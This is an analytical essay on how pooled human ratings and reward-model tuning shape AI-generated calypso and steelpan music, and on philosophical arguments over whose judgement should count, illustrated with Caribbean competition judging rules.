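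Suppose a generator makes two versions of a calypso about rising prices. Version A has a sharp verse that mocks a minister's budget speech, and version B has a smoother chorus. Insiders choose A 95% of the time, and outsiders 40%. The developer collects 20,000 comparisons, of which only 100 (0.5%) come from insiders.

Version A gets 95 votes from insiders and 7,960 from outsiders. That makes 8,055 of 20,000, or 40.3%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of A's share divided by B's:

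ln(0.403 / 0.597) ≈ −0.394

Without insiders, the gap would have been ln(0.40 / 0.60), or −0.405. The insiders were nearly unanimous, but they changed the result by only about 0.01.

The versions would tie if insiders made a share s of the comparisons such that 0.95s + 0.40(1 − s) = 0.50, which gives s ≈ 0.18. If the number of comparisons from outsiders stayed the same, the developer would need about 4,400 from insiders instead of 100.

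These figures are invented, since developers do not publish how many of their raters are insiders or how differently insiders vote. Some evidence suggests that groups of listeners can disagree about the same generated music. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), Italian and Argentinian listeners preferred a fine-tuned model, but Japanese listeners rating the same clips did not. The groups also differed demographically, so culture may not fully explain the disagreement. Nobody has published a similar comparison of Trinidadians and outsiders listening to calypso.

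If most people who request calypso are Trinidadian, insiders might also supply most of the ratings of calypso, even if they supply only 0.5% of ratings overall. That would help only if the reward model judged calypso separately from other music, which reward models don't reliably do. The MusicRL reward model, for example, was almost as accurate when the written request was left out of its input.

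*Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that pop's standard affects how SongEval, a widely used model that scores songs for aesthetic quality, rates other genres. SongEval's training set had 1,131 pop songs and only 16 "world" songs, 0.7% of the total. On two sets of real recordings, its scores closely followed how much a song resembled pop, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. When people compared pop songs with classical pieces, they chose the pop song 67.5% of the time, while SongEval chose it 80.7% of the time.

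Scarce genres don't always get low ratings. The 16 world songs in the training data averaged 3.23, slightly above rock's 3.17. Soca might do well because it is dance music with modern production.

With more than two outputs, pooling becomes less like a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting one reward to raters with different, unrecorded standards ranks outputs by Borda count, in which each voter ranks all the options and an option earns one point for every option placed below it.

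In a hypothetical poll, 60 outsiders and 40 insiders rank a tropical pop song, a witty calypso and a dull calypso. The outsiders put the pop song first, the witty calypso second and the dull one last. The insiders also put the dull one last, but they rank the witty calypso above the pop song. With two points for each first place and one for each second, the pop song gets 160 points and the witty calypso 140.

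The insiders can change this by falsely ranking the pop song last. It then drops to 120 points, the witty calypso stays at 140 and wins, and the dull one gets 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. The reward model would also learn, falsely, that calypsonians prefer a dull calypso to a decent pop song. If insiders were only 0.5% of the raters, the witty calypso would lose even if they lied.

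### How tuning turns a mild preference into a rule

A score gap of −0.394 is small. The damage comes in the next step, when the developer tunes the generator. If training finds the best possible balance between high scores and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the result is:

P_tuned(song) ∝ P_start(song) × exp(reward(song) / β)

P_start and P_tuned are the probabilities that the generator produces the song before and after tuning. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting generator, so the reward dominates when β is small. Real training only approximates this formula, and developers often stop early.

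If versions A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the probability of A divided by the probability of B after tuning is exp(−0.394 / 0.1), or about 0.019. B therefore accounts for about 98% of the outputs. If β were 1, B would get 59.7%, the same as its share of the vote.

| Insiders' share of comparisons | Raters who chose A | Score gap, A minus B | A's share of outputs at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
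| 0% | 40.0% | −0.405 | 1.7% |
| 0.5% | 40.3% | −0.394 | 1.9% |
| 5% | 42.8% | −0.292 | 5.1% |
| 10% | 45.5% | −0.180 | 14% |
| 18.2% | 50.0% | 0 | 50% |
| 25% | 53.8% | +0.150 | 82% |

A developer who recruited ten times as many insiders, raising their share of raters from 0.5% to 5%, would barely change the model's output, but the output changes almost completely as that share rises from 10% to 25%. On these numbers, recruiting a few calypsonians would have almost no effect unless the developer also changed how it combined the ratings.

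Assuming equal starting probabilities favors version A. If the generator had learned from little recent calypso, A might start at 1 in 100, and the same tuning would then reduce it to about 1 in 5,000. If A started at zero, it would stay there however high its reward, because the formula multiplies the two. A song with a tiny starting probability may also never appear during training, and then nobody can reward it.

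### Less variety in an art form that changes each season

The formula predicts that tuning with a small β will narrow a generator's output. There is little direct evidence of this in music. *MADlibs* (Keating, Schaffer and colleagues, 2026) compared three open generators with human-made music and found the output of all three less varied, but it did not compare the same generator before and after preference tuning.

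They wrote prompts in five ways, from leaving the prompt blank to filling in sentence templates with musical words, and generated 10,000 instrumental clips per method from each model. They then measured the average distance between clips as a measure of variety. It was 0.61 for a reference set of human-made music, 0.52 for DiffRhythm, 0.42 for MusicGen and 0.33 for ACE-Step. ACE-Step was the newest model and followed prompts most closely. But MusicGen is older than DiffRhythm and less varied, so variety did not decline steadily from older to newer models. Training data, model design and tuning could all have contributed to the differences.

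More imaginative requests made little difference. For a given model, the mix of keys and instruments was much the same whether the method used 64 different prompts or 10,000. The generators also produced too many songs in common keys such as C and G major, and too many with only a few instruments. A tendency towards few instruments would suit steel bands badly. The test didn't cover singing, so it doesn't show whether calypso lyrics would become repetitive too.

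Loss of variety matters more when an art form is supposed to change. Soca artists release new songs for each Carnival, and part of the appeal is that they don't sound like last year's. Suppose a producer invents a new rhythm, and 45% of raters already prefer it to the familiar one. That is a promising start among people, but if a model was equally likely to produce either rhythm before tuning, tuning with β at 0.1 would cut the new one to 12% of outputs.

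Ratings also go out of date. A reward model fitted to opinions from the 2026 season will keep rewarding the 2026 sound until the developer collects new ratings. Generators could then produce the dated soca that Watts complained about, even if every rater had been an expert. Formline changes too, but artists keep its basic shapes and rules for much longer, so old ratings of whether a design is well made would probably stay useful longer.

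### Technical remedies and their costs

A developer can raise β without collecting new data. In the example, a β of 0.5 would leave A with about 31% of the outputs instead of 2%. But the penalty applies to everything, so the generator would also improve less on qualities all raters agree on, such as clear vocals.

Reweighting counts each insider's comparison more than once. In the example of 20,000 comparisons, a weight of 199 would give the 100 insider comparisons the same total influence as the 19,900 from outsiders. Version A would then win 67.5% of the weighted vote. This result would be less precise, because one calypsonian's accidental click would count as much as 199 outsiders' choices. The weighted data would be about as informative as 398 equally weighted comparisons, by a standard formula for effective sample size. Reweighting also requires the developer to know which raters are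 insiders.

Zhang and colleagues tested a related correction on SongEval. Ordinary training minimises the average squared error between predicted and actual ratings. They cubed each song's squared error before averaging, so a song with twice the squared error counted eight times as much. They also penalised differences between each genre's average error and the overall average, which stopped the model from improving on pop but not jazz. Agreement with human preferences rose from 68.7% to 71.5%, with gains both within and between genres.

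This gain is useful and required no new ratings, but the preference test covered only the five most common genres, so it doesn't show whether the world songs benefited. Balancing genres also doesn't change who does the rating. If outsiders supplied all the ratings for the 16 world songs, giving those songs more weight would only amplify the outsiders' opinions.

Another approach is to train the model to produce the mix of outputs that gives the least satisfied group the highest possible reward, rather than maximising the average reward. This protects insiders even if there are few of them, provided the developer has enough of their ratings to estimate what they want.

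The Bradley–Terry formula gives only differences between scores, so it cannot show which group is worse off. Fitted to each group separately, it puts A 2.94 points above B for insiders and B 0.405 points above A for outsiders. Suppose the developer sets each group's less preferred version to zero and ignores the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The two groups' average scores are then equal when 12% of the outputs are A. If the developer sets each group's favourite to zero instead, they are equal when 88% are A. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the result depends on what the developer assumes each group is entitled to.

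Developers can also model raters separately. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a spread of scores for each output instead of a single score. A wide spread can mean that raters are applying different standards. In their experiments on chatbots, the method detected such differences and made the models harder to manipulate into giving harmful answers. They did not test it on music. Detecting the votes of 100 insiders among 20,000 comparisons would also be hard, because so few votes barely widen the spread.

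A more detailed version gives each rater, or each group of raters, a separate score. The developer could then see that calypsonians prefer A and outsiders prefer B. This requires many ratings from each person and a record of who gave them, which some practitioners may not want a company to keep. The developer also still has to decide whose scores to use when tuning the generator.

Using a separate reward model for each community makes that decision explicit. The developer fits a calypso model to insiders' ratings alone and uses it only for calypso requests. Version A then wins easily, and outsiders' ratings of pop have no effect. A Community Scorer, a model judge fine-tuned on ratings given on behalf of one community, applies the same idea.

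Such a model needs many ratings from a small number of people. TuneJury, the open reward model described earlier, used roughly 21,800 pairs. Matching that would take 436 pannists judging 50 pairs each, or about 5% of the highest estimate of Panorama players. That is feasible for steelpan with some money and goodwill. Montserrat has far fewer calypsonians, so they would have to manage with less data or join with other islands, whose calypso they may not consider the same as their own.

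Separate models also don't fix the sharpening problem. If calypsonians split 55–45 over whether a song should use an electronic beat, training with a calypso reward model and β at 0.1 would turn that into 88–12, strongly favoring one side while calypsonians still disagree. The developer must also decide which requests count as calypso. Someone who types "Caribbean party song" might want soca, calypso or reggae, or be happy with tropical pop.

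For the worst cases, Mehta and colleagues suggest a simpler policy, in which a generator warns users when a genre is underrepresented in its training data and declines to produce genres it has not learned at all. Refusing would inconvenience producers such as Eddie Duberry, who can turn a flawed draft into something better, but it would stop some bad imitations from circulating as calypso. To apply the policy, the developer would first have to test how badly its generator does at calypso, and nobody has published such a test.

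## What gives anyone the standing to judge a tradition's art?

A developer who keeps calypsonians' ratings separate from everyone else's still has to decide which ratings the generator should follow. The choice depends on the raters' role. A calypsonian who rates songs might be applying the company's guidelines, telling the company something it doesn't know, or making a decision the company has to respect. Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto calls these roles extension, evidence and authority, and complains that developers rarely say which one they mean.

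### Extension, evidence and authority

Under extension, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every output. Raters try to answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they think is wrong. One of Coyne's examples is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022. Its developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

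When raters' standing rests on evidence, their feedback gives the designers information they lack. This may be a fact, such as whether a steelpan is in tune, or a community's opinion, such as whether Trinidadians would find a verse offensive. The designers may disagree with this feedback at first, but ignoring it would be irrational.

If raters have authority, their decision counts because of who they are. A parliament can set a speed limit of 80 km/h without proving that 80 is the correct number, and drivers who wanted 90 still have a reason to obey. Coyne imagines raters as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer a similar reason to comply.

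The table applies his comparison to calypso, with invented questions.

| Role | Who rates | What the developer asks | How it checks the answers | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | "Which song best fits our guidelines?" | Against the designers' own answers | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant expertise | "From what you know, is this pan in tune?" | By how far raters agree | A majority verdict is usually enough |
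| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know its views well | "Would most Trinidadians call this a calypso?" | Not by agreement, because real opinions differ | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the generator be able to produce this?" | Not by agreement with each other or with the designers | Needs a separate argument about fairness; majority rule is a starting point |

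Suppose 55 of 100 raters say yes. If they were checking whether a steelpan is in tune, the other 45 probably misheard, and the developer can record a yes. If they were reporting whether Trinidadians would call a song calypso, the 55–45 split is the finding, and recording only a yes would lose it.

A vague question such as "Which song is better?" mixes the roles. One rater applies the company's guidelines, another follows her own taste, and a third tries to speak for calypso. Coyne calls this "fragmentation" and suspects it partly explains why raters so often disagree. He recommends splitting the task into separate questions, each with its own raters and its own way of combining the answers.

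Coyne would let designers decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, partly because the chatbot is their property. That is reasonable for a chatbot's tone, but calypso's style came from Trinidad, and people disagree about whether a company may treat it as a product feature.

### Misattribution

Suppose a company announces that calypsonians decide how its calypso sounds, but its staff write the guidelines, drop any calypsonian who disagrees with them more than a quarter of the time, and ignore results that would make the songs less popular. The public believes the calypsonians are in charge when they are applying the company's judgement, which Coyne calls misattribution.

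Coyne worries mainly about blame. If listeners in Port of Spain find a song insulting, the company can blame the calypsonians it used as raters, even though they had no power to stop it. Coyne describes this as something like "responsibility laundering". It would be especially unpleasant in a small community, where people would know the raters by name.

Coyne presents misattribution as a risk and does not accuse any particular company of using raters to obscure its own responsibility. Music developers disclose so little about their raters that most have made no claim to outside authority that could mislead anyone. The risk will grow if they start to advertise partnerships with practitioners. One useful test is whether the raters ever prevail when they disagree with the company, because if they never do, they have no authority.

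Extension is not dishonest if the company admits to it. The company can say, "We paid five calypsonians to apply our guidelines," which describes the job well and leaves responsibility with the company.

### Practitioners know more

The most familiar case for choosing practitioners is an argument about knowledge:

1. Some qualities of a calypso are hard to recognise without long experience of the form.
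2. Calypsonians have that experience, and most other people don't.
3. A developer should ask the people most likely to judge correctly.
4. So calypsonians should rate calypso.

This is a good argument for treating calypsonians' ratings as evidence, but not for giving calypsonians a veto, because expertise alone doesn't give someone the right to decide. The owner of a house decides whether to build it, even though an engineer knows better whether it will stand up.

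Knowledge of an art also doesn't follow membership in its culture very closely. Many Trinidadians have never written a verse or played a pan, while some foreigners have studied both for decades. In *Cultural Appropriation and the Arts*, Young (2008) defends much artistic borrowing, including from Indigenous cultures, on both aesthetic and moral grounds. His examples include the composer Steve Reich, who studied with a master drummer from Ghana, and white jazz and blues musicians from Bix Beiderbecke to Eric Clapton. *Cultural appropriation and aesthetic normativity* (2021) argues, however, that appropriation seldom results in an aesthetic achievement. Both could be right, since Young's defense only requires some appropriation to succeed. And one outsider who can judge the music well is enough to refute a rule that only insiders can.

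A defender of the argument can reply that membership was only a rule of thumb. A developer who knows nothing else about two candidates should pick the calypsonian over the stranger, but membership no longer matters once the developer can test what each candidate knows. The argument therefore doesn't support the view that insiders should decide because they are insiders.

### The community should decide about its own forms

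In *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups*, Nguyen and Strohl start with couples. Nguyen and his wife use private pet names and cheer each other up with a silly dance. The couple decides whether their friends may use the names, and needn't justify the decision. Nguyen and Strohl argue that a larger group's shared hairstyle, ceremony or kind of music can be intimate in a similar way if it gives people a sense of common identity, even if most of them have never met.

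Some requests depend on a factual claim, and others don't. "Physical contact gives me hives, so don't touch me" loses its force if there are no hives, but "Please don't touch me" needs no supporting fact. When members of a group ask outsiders not to use its music, they may be making the second kind of request, so demanding proof of harm would miss the point.

The argument can be extended to generative models:

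1. Practices that bind a group together are intimate.
2. The group may decide how far outsiders can take part in its intimate practices.
3. Generating the group's art for anyone who types a request is a way for outsiders to take part.
4. A group that may refuse can also agree on conditions, such as having its own members judge the output.

Nguyen and Strohl argue for the first two premises. The others go beyond their paper, which is about people borrowing from people. Nguyen and Strohl also think a group's wishes can be outweighed, and that those wishes matter more when the group is oppressed. A group can also open its practices to everyone, and an outsider who tries to prevent this out of concern for the group is being paternalistic.

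The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah objects to the idea that cultures own their products. In an extract from *The Lies That Bind* (2018), he points out that Asante weavers first made kente, the Ghanaian cloth, with silk thread from Asia. Soca is a mixture too. Appiah fears that cultural ownership would mostly help corporate bodies that charge other people for use. He still considers disrespect and exploitation wrong, for instance when a rich American pop star makes a fortune from South African music without giving a fair share to the musicians who taught it to him. His view therefore supports paying calypsonians, but gives them no special right to rate a model's output.

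Gutmann (2026) suggests that complaints of cultural appropriation must assume collective ownership, but Nguyen and Strohl deny this. A couple doesn't own its pet names, and a group can feel bound together by music that its grandparents borrowed. So showing that soca has mixed origins doesn't refute their view.

Carnegy-Arbuthnott (2025), in *Cultural Appropriation and Group Ownership Claims*, raises a more serious problem, which is that outsiders can use a group's style without reducing the intimacy its members share. A couple who call each other "babe" are no less intimate because millions of other couples do the same, and Trinidadians can enjoy calypso together while someone in Oslo generates one for a birthday party. Carnegy-Arbuthnott still thinks some groups can object to outsiders' use of a style, because people have an interest in controlling how they present themselves to others.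 When oppression has weakened that control, a group may need something like ownership of a style to regain it. This would cover fewer cases than Nguyen and Strohl's account, and she accepts that disagreement within the group undermines its claim.

Disagreement is also a problem for Nguyen and Strohl. In 2015, Boston's Museum of Fine Arts invited visitors to try on kimonos in front of a Monet painting. A small, multi-ethnic group of protesters objected, Japanese counter-protesters defended the event, and the museum stopped letting visitors wear the kimonos. Nguyen and Strohl criticise procedures that let the most restrictive voices overrule everyone else in this way. They suggest that an informal group has come close to a decision when many members say the same thing and very few disagree.

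Calypso rarely meets that standard. Montserrat's radio panel on AI, for example, ended without agreement. A First Nation with its own government has a way to decide, and a clan that holds a crest may have one too. Self-determination is therefore a much more useful guide for formline than for calypso, where a developer will usually find several opinions and no one entitled to choose among them.

### The people it harms should decide

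A different argument starts from the costs of bad output:

1. Bad imitations of a tradition harm its community more than anyone else.
2. The people whom a decision harms most should make it.
3. So the community should decide what a generator produces.

Matthes (2016), in *Cultural Appropriation Without Cultural Essentialism?*, explains how imitations could do this harm. Prejudice can lead an audience to take a speaker less seriously than she deserves, which philosophers call a credibility deficit. Stereotypes make this deficit worse. For example, a listener in Toronto who has heard fifty generated calypsos about palm trees may not know how to interpret a Trinidadian's angry song about the price of flour.

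Members of dominant groups often get more credit than they have earned, so even an accurate outsider can displace insiders as the recognised expert. If people come to rely on an American company to tell them what calypso is, calypsonians may lose some of their standing even if the company gets everything right. Matthes was writing about human artists, and nobody appears to have measured whether generated music has the same effect.

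Young doubts that artists do much harm to the cultures they borrow from, and says that a harmful misrepresentation would be just as wrong if an insider produced it. Matthes replies that audiences give outsiders and insiders different amounts of credit, so the source matters. In *New Objections to Cultural Appropriation in the Arts* (2021), Young remains unconvinced by Matthes, and by Nguyen and Strohl. Part of this dispute is about facts that philosophy can't settle.

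For a developer choosing raters, the second premise is the bigger problem. A good calypso about a minister may damage the minister's reputation more than anyone else's, but nobody thinks the minister should therefore decide whether it is good. The premise has to be limited to unjust harm. Matthes does this by focusing on borrowing from marginalised groups, but it can be hard to say who is marginalised. Appiah's example is Hindu nationalists who defend yoga against Western borrowers. They may look like a vulnerable minority in Ottawa, but not to a Muslim in India. Pannists, too, faced contempt from middle-class Trinidadians long before any foreign company could imitate them.

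With that limit, the argument justifies a power to block outputs better than a power to rank them. If a song repeats a degrading stereotype, the people it degrades have a strong claim to block it, but not to choose the better of two harmless choruses.

### The user and the public have a claim too

The person who requested the song also has an interest in the result. She may have paid for it and may be the only person who ever hears it. If she likes the smoother chorus, it seems officious for a calypsonian she has never met to insist on the sharper verse.

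Appiah's *Whose Culture Is It, Anyway?* makes a broader case for audiences. "It isn't peoples who experience and value art; it's men and women," he writes, and he complains that intellectual property law protects owners while neglecting listeners and readers. His main examples are museum objects, such as a Viking goblet that a Spanish museum might display. The point is stronger for songs, because generating a calypso in Oslo doesn't remove one from Trinidad.

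If a user asks for a calypso but can't recognise one, her enjoyment of the result doesn't show that she got what she asked for. Similarly, a diner can love a meal and still be wrong about whether it is halal, so she has to rely on someone who knows. The user may only have wanted a cheerful song and typed "calypso" because it came to mind. In that case she has no complaint, but the developer can't learn anything about calypso from her choice.

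Her claim also covers only her own song. Once the company stores her choice as preference data, that choice affects the songs other people get, including Trinidadians who do know what a calypso should sound like. The company can let her keep whichever version she likes without using her choice to shape everyone else's calypso.

The wider public has a better claim to decide political questions. Coyne thinks developers should seek binding input from the community on matters such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election. A similar question is whether a generator should write a calypso accusing a real minister of corruption. Calypsonians can judge whether the verse is witty, but the minister's other constituents also have a stake in what accusations a company's model generates against her.

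### Three test cases

These arguments can recommend different raters, as three invented cases show.

A sixteen-year-old in San Fernando, Trinidad, hears one calypso by a veteran singer and another by a generative model, and prefers the generated one. The singer knows more about calypso, so the teenager's opinion should count for less on questions of craft. But she is good evidence of what Trinidadian teenagers enjoy, and she belongs to the community whose wishes are supposed to matter. Telling her that no real Trinidadian would choose the generated song would be the kind of mistake Matthes warns about. He argues that tests of who is an authentic member can silence people who don't match expectations, much as stereotypes do. His example is Adrienne Keene, a scholar of Native American studies, whose membership people have questioned because of her skin colour and upbringing.

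The developer should therefore record the teenager's preference as a preference, not as a ruling that the generated song is good calypso or as her community's consent, which one teenager can't give. But if most young Trinidadians came to agree with her, the standard for good calypso might have changed. Soca also began with musicians who wanted something older calypso didn't offer.

The second case is a woman from Leeds who has arranged music for steelbands in Trinidad for thirty years. She knows enough to rate an arrangement, and probably more than most people born in Port of Spain. Whether she is an insider is less clear. Nguyen and Strohl discuss a man who wears a biker's jacket and calls himself a biker but has never ridden a motorcycle. The bikers reject him, but who counts as a biker is what he and they disagree about. The arranger has a much stronger claim, because the bands have kept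 inviting her back for three decades. Nguyen and Strohl also allow groups to grant outsiders insider status, and the bands seem to have done that here.

Matthes's work suggests caution, because a foreign company may find the arranger easier to deal with than a local arranger and start to treat her as a spokesperson for steelpan. She should rate arrangements, and she can speak for the bands if they ask her to. Unless they do, her thirty years don't entitle her to decide whether a company may train on the bands' music.

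In the third case, a generator produces a calypso, and five respected calypsonians find no fault with its verse, rhyme or band. Most Trinidadians who hear it still reject it. They may have noticed a fault that the experts missed, in which case the experts should listen again. Or they may accept that the song is well made and object to something else, such as a machine singing about hardships it has never had. The experts haven't answered that objection, because they were judging the song's quality.

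Nguyen and Strohl would let the community's settled opinion decide whether a generated calypso intrudes on something intimate. Dodd (2021), in *Style Appropriation, Intimacy, and Expressiveness*, thinks a whole group can be wrong about this. He imagines Nancy, who is offended when her friend Zadie copies her unusual home decoration. Nancy's house means as much to her as it did before, so Dodd thinks she has no real grievance. By the same reasoning, a generated calypso would breach Trinidadians' intimacy only if it made calypso less able to bind them together.

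Dodd is probably right that such mistakes are possible, but he also calls a group's wishes an extremely good guide and expects errors to be rare. A company with songs to sell is badly placed to decide that it has found an exception. It should treat the rejection as a reason not to present the song as Trinidadian calypso, even if it keeps the experts' high marks for craft.

The conflict is easier to resolve for formline. An experienced carver may find no fault in the lines of a generated raven, while the clan rejects the picture because the raven crest belongs to them. Both judgements can be correct, but the clan should decide whether anyone uses the picture.

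### Could custodianship or a mandate give raters authority?

Coyne doubts that anyone acquires authority just by becoming a rater. He suggests that raters gain it when they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by them. This would work badly for a small tradition. Trinidad and Tobago has about 1.4 million of the world's 8 billion people, so a random sample of 1,000 people worldwide would have about an 84% chance of including nobody from there. Sampling only Trinidadians would help, but it would leave out Vincentian and Montserratian calypsonians, and most of the sample would have no special knowledge of calypso. Somebody has to decide which population counts before sampling it.

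Authority can have a basis other than random selection. Coyne himself mentions consent, fairness and usefulness as grounds philosophers have given for it, and custodianship could rest on all three. Where a community has entrusted a story or crest to particular people under rules its members accept, those people can make decisions about it without resembling the population, just as judges can decide cases without being a random sample of the public.

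This authority is narrow. The custodians of one crest can't approve another clan's, and none of them can rule on formline as a whole. They can also abuse their position, since, as Matthes notes, a marginalised group can have its own hierarchies. It may help to think of them as trustees, Appiah's word for the Nigerian government's role in looking after ancient sculptures for humanity. A trustee has to use her powers for other people's benefit, so she is failing at the job if she rejects every new design merely to protect her own sales.

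Calypso has no custodians of this kind, because anyone may write a calypso. Its practitioners could instead give some raters a mandate, for example by a vote of an association's members. The members would have to define what the raters may decide, and would need a way to withdraw the mandate. An association of pannists could then speak for pannists about the steelpan, though not for everyone who listens to calypso. The company could not choose the raters or dismiss them for disagreeing, because the raters would then be extending the company's judgement again.

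A group can also give a mandate to experts. Coyne regards evidence and authority as compatible, and cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts we respect both because they tend to be right and because of how we choose the jurors. Steel bands could likewise appoint their best arrangers. The developer would still have to agree to follow the arrangers' judgments, because the bands cannot give anyone control over a company's model.

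Unlike random selection, custodianship and mandates can also protect an art form that most people dislike. A random sample of Trinidadians in 1948 might well have voted against the steelpan, but raters appointed by the steel bands would not have.

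## How do calypso and steelpan already judge their own work?

Pan Trinbago, the organisation steel bands belong to, picks and trains the judges for Panorama and writes the criteria. Calypso competitions across the Caribbean also have panels and mark sheets. A developer who wanted insiders' ratings could therefore borrow written scoring criteria, a voting rule and perhaps some experienced raters, but would also inherit some long-running arguments about all three.

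In St Vincent, singers help write the judging criteria. In May 2026, the Calypsonians Association agreed a new mark sheet for the national monarch competition and sent it to the Carnival Development Corporation for approval, according to iWitness News (2026). Its president, Earl "Cabba" Bennett, said the criteria differed little from the old ones but now had sub-elements to guide the judges. The association also wanted judges to add up their own scores, with an auditor checking the totals. Previously, an official had carried the sheets to the auditor, who produced the results on a computer. This comes close to giving raters a mandate, although the corporation has the final say on the criteria.

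### Barbados turns marks into ranks

The main calypso contest in Barbados is Pic-o-de-Crop, part of the summer festival Crop Over. Under the National Cultural Foundation's 2026 rules, each judge in the final can give a song up to 100 marks.

| Criterion | Marks | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| Melody | 30 | Whether the tune is strong, memorable and suited to the song's message |
| Lyrics | 35 | Structure and development of the theme (12), wordcraft (15), prosody (8) |
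| Rendition | 25 | Vocal delivery (15) and stagecraft (10) |
| Arrangement | 5 | How well instruments and backing vocals support the song |
| Presentation | 5 | Costumes, props, dancers and other theatre |

Prosody is the fit between the words and the music. If the strong beat falls on "of" in "the price of flour", the line loses marks for prosody even if the joke is good.

The 18 finalists are the reigning monarch and 17 singers who qualify from the preliminary round. The foundation uses each judge's marks only to rank the finalists. A judge's first place is worth 50 points, second 40, third 35, fourth 27 and fifth 22. The next five places earn 18, 15, 13, 11 and 10, and each place after that earns one point less than the one before, down to 2 for last. The singer with the most points wins.

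The rules don't fix the number of judges, so suppose there are three and that they give two songs these marks:

| Judge | Song A | Song B |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 92 marks, 1st place, 50 points | 88 marks, 2nd place, 40 points |
| Second judge | 91 marks, 1st place, 50 points | 89 marks, 2nd place, 40 points |
| Third judge | 86 marks, 5th place, 22 points | 90 marks, 1st place, 50 points |
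| Total | 269 marks, 122 points | 267 marks, 130 points |

Song B wins by 130 points to 122, although two of the three judges put A first and A has more marks. A loses 28 points for its single fifth place, more than the 20 B loses for its two second places. B would also win under the Borda count, which pooled reward models tend to follow.

Whether A or B wins can also depend on which other songs reach the final. If the three songs the third judge placed between A and B had not reached it, A would have been that judge's second choice and would have won by 140 points to 130, though no judge had changed their mind about either song. A developer who asks raters to rank several generated calypsos at once has the same problem, because the winner can depend on which other songs are in the batch.

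Ranks have an advantage over marks because they give every judge the same influence. If one judge spreads marks between 40 and 95 while another keeps them between 85 and 92, adding the marks would give the first judge far more influence. But ranks discard how far apart the marks were and any sign that a judge thought the whole field was poor.

The uneven point gaps between places also help songs that divide the judges. If one judge on a panel of five ranks a song first and the other four rank it tenth, it gets 90 points, the same as a song that all five rank sixth. With equal gaps, the second song would be well ahead. Whoever wrote this table decided how much one judge's enthusiasm should count, and a developer makes a similar decision in choosing how to combine ratings.

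### How Panorama scores a steel band

A large band at Panorama has 100 to 125 players and performs one tune for about eight minutes. The tune can be calypso, soca or chutney (Indo-Caribbean dance music). Pan Trinbago's *Amended Rules and Regulations 2023* (2022) let each judge award up to 40 points for arrangement, 40 for general performance, 10 for tone and 10 for rhythm. Sokah2Soca's *Panorama* (2025) reports that the split was the same in 2025, when Joanna Short explained the system to a panel at the University of Trinidad and Tobago.

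An older mark sheet shows in more detail what the judges reward. The *2005 Trinidad Steel band Music Panorama Rules & Points Breakdown*, from When Steel Talks, lists 12 points for re-harmonisation, which means putting new chords under the familiar tune, and 8 for motivic development, in which the arranger reworks a short fragment of the melody throughout the piece. The introduction and melodic development also get 8 each. These total 36 of the 40 arrangement points, so the published list seems to be missing something. General performance covers interpretation, dynamics, creativity and the balance between sections of the band.

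Six judges mark the semi-finals and the final. After the last band has played, a ballot removes one judge's scores. Pan Trinbago then drops the highest and lowest of each band's five remaining scores and adds up the other three, for a maximum of 300. Trinidad Guardian's *Chord Masters crowned 2027 single pan champs* (2026) reports that Chord Masters won the 2027 title for single-pan bands, whose players have one drum each, with 289 points in November 2026. That would be an average of about 96 for each of the three scores that counted.

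Dropping the highest and lowest scores limits how much a biased judge can change the result. Suppose five judges would honestly give a band 90, 91, 92, 93 and 94, so the middle three add up to 276. If the judge whose honest score is 90 gives 100 as a favour, the total rises to 279. The band gains three points, whereas it would have gained ten if all five scores counted.

Dropping the highest and lowest scores also limits the influence of a judge who hears something the others miss. If four judges give an unusual arrangement 78, 79, 80 and 81, it gets 240 points whether the fifth judge gives it 82 or 96. If a calypsonian were the only person on a panel of five who knew calypso, a developer who treated extreme ratings as errors could discard her ratings in the same way.

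In May 2024, Pan Trinbago trained about 100 adjudicators over three days in the criteria, how to analyse a performance and the history of the steelpan, according to its *Panorama 2025 Adjudication Process*. The four preliminary panels need only 16 judges in total, so steelpan has many more trained raters than Panorama uses at one time. Another Pan Trinbago workshop aimed to teach judges to write comments that match their marks. Bands can watch officials open the preliminary score sheets and take a copy, but they can't appeal.

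### Does the Panorama rubric reward European ideas of music?

Terms such as "re-harmonisation" and "motivic development" could come from a conservatory. In *Arrangers, adjudicators and judging criteria*, a master's thesis at the University of the West Indies, Diaz (2017) asks whether the norms behind the Panorama rubric belong to European classical music rather than Trinidad's creolised popular music. He studied the 2013 contest for single-pan bands and used interviews and questionnaires.

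Diaz emphasises how judging affected innovation. Judges commented mainly on what the rubric prescribes, so unfamiliar techniques got little recognition and arrangers were content to reproduce accepted ones in the hope of winning. A rubric of entirely local origin could have the same effect.

In *Comments on the Panorama Rules 2011*, Jeannine Remy (2011), who has judged, arranged and played for Panorama, gives a different account of where the criteria came from. None of the three judges at the first contest in 1963 played pan, and one was a commander from the American naval base. But Remy argues that the players then educated the judges. Arrangers such as Anthony Williams and Ray Holman found new ways to take a verse and chorus apart, and judges used Western musical terms to describe what they heard.

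Remy and Diaz could both be right. Pan players may have invented the techniques, but a mark sheet that names them may still discourage new ones. In *Challenging the Trinidad and Tobago panorama construct*, Ziegler (2015) describes a "Panorama formula" built from past arrangers' ideas and says that people who push beyond it often go unrewarded. One of his examples is Liam Teague, who complained in Newsday's *The shackles of Panorama* that some judges had never played pan or written for it. Teague wanted comments specific enough to disagree with, such as that he had put a diminished scale in the wrong place.

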